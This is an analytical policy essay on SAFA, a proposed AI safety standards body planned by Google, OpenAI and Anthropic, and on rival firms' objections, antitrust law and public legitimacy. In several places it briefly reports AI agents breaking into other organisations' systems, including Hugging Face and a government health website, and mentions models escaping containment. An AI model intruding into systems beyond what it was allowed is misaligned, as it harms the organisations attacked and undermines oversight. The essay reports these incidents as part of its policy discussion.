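Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it opened. Yet Amodei was willing to act before such an agency existed. In an essay of 12 September he proposed three steps, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists as permanent access for third-party evaluators, common safety standards among the frontier laboratories, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for any rival.

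Microsoft's support is weaker. Nadella praised the idea in July, but Microsoft is not one of the three companies that went on to plan SAFA.

### From a draft order to SAFA

Two days after Amodei's essay, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing their own standards body and that Hassabis's July essay had prompted the talks. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

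Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its 24 September report. Other outlets summarised that report, and Stan noted that her outlet had not independently verified it.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis proposed. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest summary, reports that the White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, which stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, since Gold also mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

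If that is right, the companies asked for government oversight rather than trying to escape it, and the White House told them to agree among themselves. But the resulting body still lacks the public half of Hassabis's design.

SAFA's planned work, as 李 describes it, has four parts:

- supporting tests of models by third parties before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
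- specifying how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

Common rules would be new even for the three founders. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* points out that each assesses risk under its own framework, so the same event might count as serious at one company but not at another.

The working group had not decided who could become a member. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models crossed its thresholds. The group had also not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already tests models, but some people in the industry doubted that it had enough money and technical expertise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body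 By Early 2027* (2026). None of the reports explained what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

The founders hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, none of them appears to have announced a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of DeepMind, and he told reporters he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

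On 30 November OpenAI published another call for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observed that it left open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. OpenAI also wrote that it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Eleven weeks after confirming the talks with Google and Anthropic, it had apparently not yet learned even this from them.

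### The gravest risks come from a few developers

If only a few companies can build a model that plans a major cyberattack, a rule that applies to those companies addresses the danger. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have set every recent capability record, so a body made up of those three could look for each new danger where it is likely to appear first. Hassabis exempts less capable models for the same reason. Testing a university's small model would cost money and find very little.

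How long this argument holds depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have the cyber capabilities then causing alarm and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. In the same newsletter in which he reported growing support for the standards body, Kahn wrote that Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside every voluntary arrangement, had shocked the world with a new model, Kimi K3.

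Suppose that in January a member's model becomes able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the member keeps that ability behind safeguards. If the first open-weight model reaches the same level 18 months later, governments have time to prepare, for example by tightening checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. If it gets there in four months, they may not even have agreed on who is responsible. The body's tests are useful in both cases because they reveal the danger before other developers' models reach that level. But the tests mainly provide a warning, and the protection ends once a careless developer catches up.

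A slowdown among the members would shorten the warning. If they held back for six months and the followers did not, an 18-month lead would become 12 months. But a follower that trains its models on the leaders' outputs would probably slow down too.

Hassabis's definition of a frontier model creates another difficulty. He wants the body to update its thresholds regularly, to "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities". If this means the thresholds rise with the best models, in two years a developer could match the most dangerous model of 2026 and be exempt, because its model would no longer be at the frontier. The body could instead fix a threshold at a certain level of danger, but more developers would cross it every year, and a coalition of three would cover less and less of the risk.

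Hassabis would deal with the followers at the mandatory stage, when the tests would also apply to foreign and open models. Mandatory testing could stop an American company from selling access to an untested model, but it could not recall an open model after its release.

The claim that a few developers matter most is a good reason to start with them, but it does little to justify stopping there, and Hassabis does not propose that.

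### A unanimity rule gives the least careful firm a veto

If a body needs every developer's consent, its rules can be no stricter than the least willing developer will accept. Suppose a body of ten developers is deciding how long before release a model must go to outside testers. Three would accept 30 days, two would accept 14 days, two would accept a week, and three would not hand the model over at all. The only rule all ten would accept is one that requires no outside testing. If the body doesn't need everyone's consent, the first three can adopt a 30-day rule without waiting for the others.

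The stalled White House order is a real example of something similar. If 李's account is right, public opposition from the heads of two companies helped stop a body that three leading developers wanted, although neither company had a vote.

This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity, but it doesn't by itself justify a coalition of three firms. In the example, a 14-day rule would attract five firms and a one-week rule would attract seven. Founders who insist on 30 days are accepting fewer members in exchange for a stricter rule, which may be the right choice, but they have to justify it separately. They could also set a one-week rule for all seven firms and a stricter rule for the three that accept it.

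A body that decides by majority can admit reluctant developers without giving them a veto, so the risk of a veto is not a reason to exclude them. Reluctant developers are also not necessarily careless. One of the three firms that refused outside testing might run better tests of its own, or fear that the testers would leak its model.

One of the proponents' own arguments supports wider membership. OpenAI wants shared standards so that taking more precautions does not put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Standards shared by three companies prevent that disadvantage only among those three. If OpenAI waits 30 days before a release and a rival outside the body does not, the rival gains up to a month.

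Companies as strong as OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, may be able to absorb a month's delay. InfoCom reports that OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at what it called a competitive cost, and that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks. Delaying training is not quite the same as delaying release, but both companies were evidently prepared to lose some time without a guarantee that their rivals would do the same.

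### Small groups agree faster and can admit others later

Governments have made this argument too. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Like-minded countries and organisations would agree on categories of incident, find out what worked and build confidence before anyone designed a wider framework. The National reported in December that the British government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". An earlier paper, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), compared three sizes of group for writing international standards: one made up of the Seoul Declaration's signatories, one that included both the United States and China, and one that was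 globally inclusive.

The evidence on whether smaller groups move faster is mixed. Nearly five months after Hassabis's essay, three companies that agreed on the general idea had apparently not launched a body, while larger groups of companies had signed the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Those texts were much less specific than SAFA's planned rules, and it is much easier to agree that independent auditors are a good thing than to agree on who qualifies as one. The difficulty of the subject seems to matter at least as much as the number of companies.

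A small group of market leaders can also face a legal obstacle, because competitors who agree on how to release their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that laboratories could coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Three dominant firms acting alone are especially likely to attract such suspicion, though a wider membership might not remove the legal problem.

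The promise to admit others later matters only if others do join, and some cases are encouraging. The FMF and the 2023 White House commitments both gained companies after launch. In September 2026, leaders of the European Union and 20 other countries called for international oversight of frontier AI, and by late October leaders of 11 more countries had endorsed the call, according to The Straits Times.

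To support this argument, SAFA would need an example of a developer that objected to a demanding standard, watched it work for a while and then accepted it. None of the examples above quite fits. The FMF's two later members had already made the White House commitments, so joining was hardly a change of position. Countries that endorse a declaration do not have to delay a product.

Of the developers outside SAFA, Nvidia has come closest to joining, though not very close. In December, after Huang's reported opposition to the White House order, the company signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the other signatories. But The National reported that the principles were not meant to shape a future regulatory system.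 Nvidia's signature shows that it will endorse general language alongside SAFA's founders, but not that it would let SAFA test its models.

Hassabis expects prestige to draw developers in, since only a company with a frontier-class model could call itself a Frontier Lab. This might well appeal to a start-up that had just reached the frontier, but probably less to Meta, which is already prominent. The terms of entry may matter more. A developer that joins in the second year has to accept thresholds and procedures that its competitors wrote in the first, unless the founders agree to reopen them. SAFA had not settled its membership rules in September, so its founders could still offer to reopen them for later members.

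### Working standards give later law something to adopt

Hassabis's plan moves from voluntary tests to compulsory ones, and he believes the second stage "could quickly follow" the first. Legislators rarely know how to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and by the time they have learned, the models will have changed. But if developers and independent experts have already spent a year using and correcting a test, legislators can require it by law.

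According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government the power to block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to verify that models are safe. Somebody would have to decide which organisations were competent to do this, and certifying auditors is one of SAFA's planned functions, so the case for going ahead without every developer looks good on this point.

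The case looks weaker for the third bill, the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet government standards. Australia is also moving towards binding law without waiting for a private body. Its government announced in November that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). An OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website prompted the announcement. Officials who draft such laws may borrow from SAFA if it has something ready, but they can start without it.

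It is also uncertain whether the companies will have anything worth a legislature adopting. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found considerable ambiguity about what to standardise in advanced AI, when, and who should do it. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is one company's unfinished attempt to settle what to standardise. It would set capability limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also came from internal code, so outsiders could not verify them.

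Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would leave time for improvements. But the White House Accord's deadline for hiring external auditors is 31 December, which leaves almost no time. The Accord sets no criteria for auditors, so each company will have to use its own unless SAFA publishes criteria before then.

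## The objections of developers who stay out

SAFA has no members yet, so no developer has formally declined to join it. But Meta, Nvidia and xAI reportedly helped stop the federally supervised body that SAFA's founders first wanted, and Meta had already refused to sign the European Union's code for AI developers. Some of their reasons apply to any rule that could delay a release, while others apply only to rules written by competitors.

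### What Meta, xAI and Nvidia have opposed

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other requirements harmful to innovation.

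Independent experts drafted the Code, so neither company could object that its rivals had written it.

The next dispute was in Washington, where the Trump administration shelved an executive order in May 2026 that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, but no licensing. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the White House to call it off, and that OpenAI had supported the order. According to a Politico story relayed by Fortune (2026), Sacks opposed it because he feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

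Hassabis proposed his standards body in July. On 10 August Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he opposed much of what the body would do without mentioning the proposal. A week later he discussed the body with Trump by phone. Sophia Cai and Charles Rollet revealed the call in Politico on 3 September. According to Mint's summary of their report, a senior White House official confirmed that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. But another person briefed on the call said that he did not ask Trump to reverse course and only urged him to choose appointees who shared Zuckerberg's light-touch approach. In the first account Zuckerberg objected to having the body at all, while in the second he could have accepted one run by people he trusted.

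Later in September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had each told Trump they opposed the plan. According to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*, they were mainly concerned that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü* adds that they expected it to obstruct competition.

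These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are broadly consistent with what the three men have said in public. Huang said at a conference, "We don't need new laws", and argued that the industry could have both speed and safety. That is a reason to oppose a compulsory regulator, but hardly a voluntary body, which needs no new law. He also signed the White House Accord at the end of September, although its text suggests that legislators may later want to codify its terms.

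Musk proposed an alternative in an interview with The Economist in July. Leading developers would hold a call every few weeks and let rivals examine major new models before release, and government would step in only if a company ignored a serious concern. He thinks competitors are better than officials at spotting technical risks, according to CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview*. By September he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies to test one another's models. None of xAI's rivals had agreed, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*.

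### Rivals write rules that suit themselves

Suppose a standards body has to decide how to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks. It could test the product as customers use it, with filters that block dangerous requests, or test the model with the filters removed. A company that runs its models on its own servers would prefer the first test, because the filters would improve its result. An open-weight developer may gain nothing from filters, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Two models with the same abilities could therefore get different results under the first test.

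Three companies that sell mostly closed models would have a commercial reason to choose that test. They might also be right to choose it, since a filter that users cannot remove makes a product safer. Either reason could lead to the same rule, so the objection is hard to prove or dismiss. An outsider would need to know whether the founders considered a test that open-weight models could pass, such as checking that a model was trained without dangerous biological data, and if so, why they rejected it.

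The companies behind SAFA had been thinking about the rules before anyone else could vote on them. According to Lawfare, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June, and Google's already used the FINRA structure. The Lawfare contributor who recounts this history had proposed a federally supervised body of the same type in April, so the structure was not simply something Google invented for its own benefit. The founders could still favour themselves in the detailed tests and thresholds, but SAFA has not published any.

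Hassabis's plan would have given some protection against this through an independent board majority and federal oversight. If the press accounts are right, the objectors helped remove that oversight. The risk that three companies will write rules for everyone else is greater under SAFA than under the original plan.

Peer review might not solve the problem either. Under Musk's plan, xAI and its rivals would examine each other's models, which is fairer to xAI than a body in which it has no vote. But the reviewers would still be competitors, and one that wanted to delay a rival's release could raise a doubtful concern. The eight or nine members he listed are all leading developers, so smaller companies would have no more say than they have in SAFA.

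### Fixed costs fall hardest on small developers

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. If outside tests and an audit cost $5 million for each new model, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.025% of it per model, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%. A large company might even welcome a testing and audit requirement, because it would take a far larger share of a new competitor's revenue.

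AI Central, a commentary newsletter, objects that the Accord's four layers of control match teams and committees that the largest developers already have, whereas open-weight developers, mid-sized competitors and independent researchers would have to create them. It also argues that if Congress later turns the Accord into law, the signatories will have written the rules and complied with them in advance.

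The argument is economically sound, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia are odd companies to make it. They could all afford any plausible audit, and they all signed the Accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly wrote. The objection to established companies writing rules that smaller ones may later have to follow applies to Meta's draft as well as Google's.

Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier protects a start-up with a modest model, but the expense and delay of review begin just as a small developer becomes good enough to compete. The body could reduce the expense by charging fees in proportion to revenue or paying for a newcomer's first tests. But a 30-day review takes 30 days for everyone, and that delay will hurt a start-up with one product and six months of cash more than it hurts Google.

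Nobody has shown how large the effect would be. SAFA has not announced any fees. Others make the argument on behalf of smaller developers, who have said much less publicly about SAFA than Meta has about regulation.

### Delay helps whoever does not wait

Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He concludes that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. If Hassabis's review added the full 30 days, it would use up half of a two-month lead.

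But testing need not delay a release by 30 days, because a company often has a finished model for weeks before launch, and testers could use that time. Zuckerberg's own proposal relies on similar timing. He wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of a model during training, along with engineers to help it repair weak points in critical systems. This would give defenders a head start before the public gets the model.

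Early access to an unfinished model gives defenders more time to fix vulnerabilities in a hospital or power station than a review just before launch would. But the unfinished version may lack abilities that the final one has, because later training and better tools for using the model can add skills. Early access is therefore a good way to prepare defenders but a less reliable way to decide whether the final model is safe. Zuckerberg does not offer it for that second purpose, and in his plan the government would not have to approve the release. He does accept that when American developers are more than a few months ahead, taking extra time "may lead to safer solutions". So he and Hassabis disagree partly about who should decide when there is time to spare.

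The delay argument is also incomplete as an objection to a voluntary body. Outsiders gain when members wait, so a purely self-interested Meta should be glad to see its rivals join, provided it can stay out. It has more to fear from the next stage, when tests become compulsory for everyone who sells in the American market. Sacks's warning about a later administration links the voluntary body to compulsory tests, and Hassabis openly intends to make that move, so the objectors understood the plan and disagreed with where it leads.

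Compulsory tests would apply to Chinese models in the United States too, so a Chinese company could not overtake Meta there by skipping them. It could still do so in Brazil or Indonesia, where an American requirement would delay only the American product.

### A different view of the danger

The objection with the widest consequences is about what a safety body should try to prevent. Zuckerberg says he is more worried about centralization than "any of the specific risks others are talking about" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). In his essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects that trials would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and AI itself, and wants many different systems that check one another.

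Zuckerberg considers a leading developer that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself "the most dangerous scenario" for human control of AI. On this view, a body that tests models for dangerous abilities addresses only half of the problem. If it found a model dangerous and the developer kept the model for internal use, the body would record a success. A company that believes this cannot resolve its objection by joining and arguing for better tests, because it would think the body was increasing the danger even if the tests were accurate.

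Admission criteria can exclude a developer over such a disagreement. The FMF requires members to acknowledge the risks of frontier models, which Meta evidently found acceptable, since it joined. Zuckerberg also accepts in his essay that misuse and loss of control are real concerns. Meta might find it harder to accept a stricter criterion, such as agreeing to withhold a model that fails a biological test, without giving up its argument.

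The dispute also involves distrust of the testers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people treat catastrophe from AI as a leading priority. An evaluator's opinions do not make its measurements wrong, but they may affect which dangers it looks for and how much evidence it demands before raising an alarm. If every approved evaluator came from one school of thought, a developer outside that school would have a reasonable complaint.

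The case for wide distribution is strongest in cybersecurity. A defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw, and then fix it for everyone. Zuckerberg points out that companies dealing with recent security incidents, including Hugging Face, relied on open models. The case is much weaker in biology. Giving more people the ability to make a dangerous virus does not protect anyone from the first person who makes one. Defenders need vaccines, factories and months of time, and a chatbot supplies none of these directly.

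Zuckerberg recognises some of this. He wants tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of new treatments, and he would change strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That might be good enough if the first example is a failed scam, but with an engineered pathogen the first example could be an epidemic. The choice between his view and Hassabis's therefore depends a good deal on whether smaller incidents that could serve as warnings come before the gravest ones, and neither man can show whether they do.

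### Why antitrust law is suspicious of such agreements

Developers also have a legal reason to be careful about joining. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies normally hurry to release better models because customers may otherwise go to a rival. If they all agree to wait until March, none loses customers by waiting, and customers get the better models later, which resembles the effect of an agreement to produce less.

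Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition is itself dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make a rather similar argument.

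Courts treat technical standards more leniently, since a common test can help customers compare products, but they also look at who voted. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a model wiring code that a private association publishes and many American states and cities adopt as law. The association was considering approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, as an alternative to steel. Steel producers recruited 230 new members, paid for them to attend the annual meeting and told them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

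The steel companies had followed the letter of the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit producer, also argued that because governments would adopt the result, the vote was a form of lobbying and so protected under antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a private association is not a legislature when its voting members include people with a financial interest in the outcome. A company that exercises decision-making power in such an association can be liable for the harm its standard causes in the market. Private standards merit favourable antitrust treatment when they rest on expert judgement and procedures prevent interested members from biasing the result.

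SAFA's three founders hold all the votes, so they would have more control over its standards than the steel producers, who had to bring in 230 people to win by four votes. The ruling does not make a three-company body unlawful. A challenger would have to show that a standard unreasonably harmed competition, and a well-founded virus test probably would not. But if SAFA approved a test that open-weight models always failed, and large customers then stopped buying them, an excluded developer could cite this case.

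Companies that lobby to stop a safety body run less antitrust risk than companies that set one up. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk took their case to the President, and antitrust law generally protects genuine attempts to persuade the government, even when their purpose is to hurt a competitor.

Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who said he was "deeply suspicious" of requests for antitrust waivers, appears to share the abstainers' view of their rivals. The newsletter AI Central writes that he has publicly described the laboratories' safety campaign as a moat, a way to keep competitors out by raising the cost of compliance. AI Central holds that opinion itself, so its paraphrase may be stronger than his words. His agency's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, which became public on 30 September, concerns how they disclosed and contained incidents involving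 their agents, not whether their safety campaign keeps competitors out.

The legal risk depends on the body's design. A body that publishes a test and lets each member choose its release date carries much less legal risk than one that organises a joint slowdown, which Hassabis also had in mind. Musk's peer review could be riskier than either, because rivals would see one another's unreleased products and could learn about prices, features and timing as well as dangers. Independent testers who keep commercial information confidential avoid most of that risk. A developer could agree with all of SAFA's safety rules and still stay out on its lawyers' advice.

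A company that acts alone has no such problem, and Zuckerberg prefers this approach. He wrote on X that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace. Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without first asking others to do the same, which is some evidence that a developer can restrain itself. But his claim about incentives is difficult to reconcile with his essay. If a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, a company loses a great deal by pausing for two months, and its incentive to be careful has to outweigh that loss every time.

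### Telling principle from self-interest

Meta has joined four of the five AI arrangements, including the FMF and the Accord, so it objects to particular designs rather than to safety commitments as such. In all four, Meta still decides when to release a model. The Accord brings in an outside auditor but gives it no power to stop anything. The European Code, the shelved order of May and the body that Hassabis proposed would all have given outsiders a larger role. Meta's absence from the Paris Call fits this pattern less well, since that text is not binding either.

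Meta would want to keep that control whether it sincerely believed in distributed power or simply disliked interference, so the pattern does not show which motivates it. Its philosophy also matches its commercial interests. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* notes that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds, so it would lose sales if they slowed down or if fewer of them survived.

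Critics have also questioned the essay's timing and its author. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, point out that it appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. Austin (2026), a former Meta vice president of civil rights, wondered "which Mark Zuckerberg wrote it". These are fair reasons to read the essay sceptically, but they do not rebut its arguments. The fixed-cost argument is no stronger or weaker when it comes from Meta than from a start-up. SAFA's founders have interests too, but that does not refute the case for testing.

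Observers can tell whether a developer objects from principle or self-interest only when the two motives would lead it to act differently, for example when a proposed rule favours it. Suppose Congress proposed to codify the Accord, which Meta drafted. A company that sincerely feared rules written by incumbents would still ask for changes to protect smaller developers, while one that only disliked its rivals' rules would support the text as it stands.

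A developer's objections can also be judged by what it does voluntarily. Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them, and that an industry-wide version of this process would be helpful. This constructive proposal could become the basis of a body that Meta would join. Its value depends on whether the directors can refuse to approve a release. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's voting shares, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. His case for self-restraint would be much stronger if the directors held back an important model and kept their seats.

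The founders could also test the objections by removing the grounds for them. SAFA might give open-weight developers seats before it writes its first test, charge small companies less, and promise that a review will never delay a release beyond a fixed date. Meta might still refuse to join because it considers any central gatekeeper dangerous, but it could no longer object that its rivals had written the rules without it.

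## The case that no body run by firms can speak for the public

Some critics would object to SAFA just as strongly even if it gave Meta, Nvidia and xAI seats and a vote on every test, because most of the people a dangerous model could hurt are not developers.

If all ten developers joined the imaginary Council, they could unanimously agree that a member may release a model when testers estimate a chance below one in a thousand per year that it will help someone disable a hospital network. The developers would earn money from the release, while patients who were never consulted would bear the danger. Refusing to buy the model would not protect those patients, because the danger comes from a stranger's use of it.

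The Council's rule combines an estimate with a decision. Estimating the chance that a model helps an attacker is a technical problem, and developers may well know more about it than anyone else. Deciding whether one in a thousand is low enough means deciding how much danger people should have to accept, and knowing how to train models gives nobody a special right to do that. Yet the companies that signed in Seoul already do it, since each chose the threshold at which it would call a severe risk intolerable.

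Even people who work in AI can be harmed by it without belonging to the industry's bodies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its tests. Hugging Face is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and being at risk from frontier models would not help it qualify.

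### Who makes the objection

Campaigners were making this argument within months of the first White House commitments. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called voluntary commitments from AI companies "an inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of human extinction. A stricter commitment might be sufficient, but it would still be inappropriate if the objection is that the wrong people are deciding. Miotti and Wasil wanted a multinational consortium that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight.

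Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, has made both complaints. In 2024 he welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Computer Weekly that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support for it. He added that the public needed "a much stronger say" in decisions about its future, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*.

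A year later Bengio and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter later had 463 signatories from 34 countries, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The scientists asked developers to keep models with strong hacking abilities disconnected from the internet for now. They also wanted an international body to standardise safer ways of connecting such models and to record every case in which a model escaped its containment. Developers would have to report these cases, and the body would eventually publish them.

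CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the letter's signatories considered voluntary industry commitments inadequate. The letter doesn't mention voluntary commitments or the White House Accord, but its call for compulsory reporting to an outside body is hard to reconcile with leaving oversight to the companies.

The letter makes a stronger case against company control than for public control. The scientists want the new body to work "for the public good" and to be set up in consultation with governments and a wide range of experts. They do not specify who would appoint its members or who could remove them. Several hundred researchers have less to gain from a release than a developer does, but they are not elected either. In Scharpf's terms, the scientists offer output legitimacy but leave input legitimacy mostly unaddressed.

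Others distrust self-regulation without sharing the scientists' fears. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and later a senior executive at Meta, said in September that AI laboratories could not keep marking their own homework (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). A month later he dismissed the direst warnings about the technology as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). A person can think that AI will never threaten humanity and still not want a company to judge its own product. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

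### Critics inside the Partnership on AI

A body run by firms could try to answer the objection by inviting the public's advocates to join. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies set up in September 2016, did this. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, and VentureBeat (2020) counted over half of them as non-profit, civic or human rights groups. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union were members.

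Baidu and Access Now both left the Partnership in 2020. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, had been a member for less than two years, and the Partnership could repair that loss of coverage by recruiting another Chinese developer. The departure of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, did not change the Partnership's coverage of developers, but it raised doubts about what the civil society members were there to do.

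When Access Now joined about a year earlier, it hoped for a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives and wanted to help create and enforce accountability mechanisms. It already thought that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

Access Now wrote in its October 2020 resignation letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members' views differed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and saw no prospect that the Partnership would support one.

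The last complaint is weaker than the others. An organisation that joins a mixed body cannot expect to win every argument, and plenty of reasonable people opposed a total ban on facial recognition. If Access Now had left only because it lost that argument, it would have been acting much like a company that leaves because it dislikes a rule. The charge that companies did not listen is more damaging, because it would hold even if Access Now had been wrong about the ban.

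Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat in reply that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge. She also cited work on fairness and transparency, but declined to name the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

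Two years is a short time, and the Partnership did some useful work. In November 2020 it announced a public database of AI incidents, six years before the scientists asked for a compulsory one. But outsiders could not check Lyons's claim of influence without knowing which companies had changed what. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whether a human rights group had shaped a paper or merely belonged to the Partnership.

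Facial recognition shows why holding a majority of members may bring little influence. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology, while the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported bans on it. A body that seeks consensus among such members will probably take no position, and the Partnership took none. That outcome favors the sellers, who can carry on as before. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police in June 2020, during the largest protests in the country's history. The timing suggests that outside pressure moved them more than discussions within the Partnership did.

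A member in Access Now's position could understandably conclude that it had been lending the Partnership its reputation, though Access Now did not write this. The Partnership could list a human rights organisation among its members whether or not any company took that organisation's advice. Even if the advice changed nothing, the Partnership would gain credibility from having the organisation as a member, and the organisation would have only a place at the meetings.

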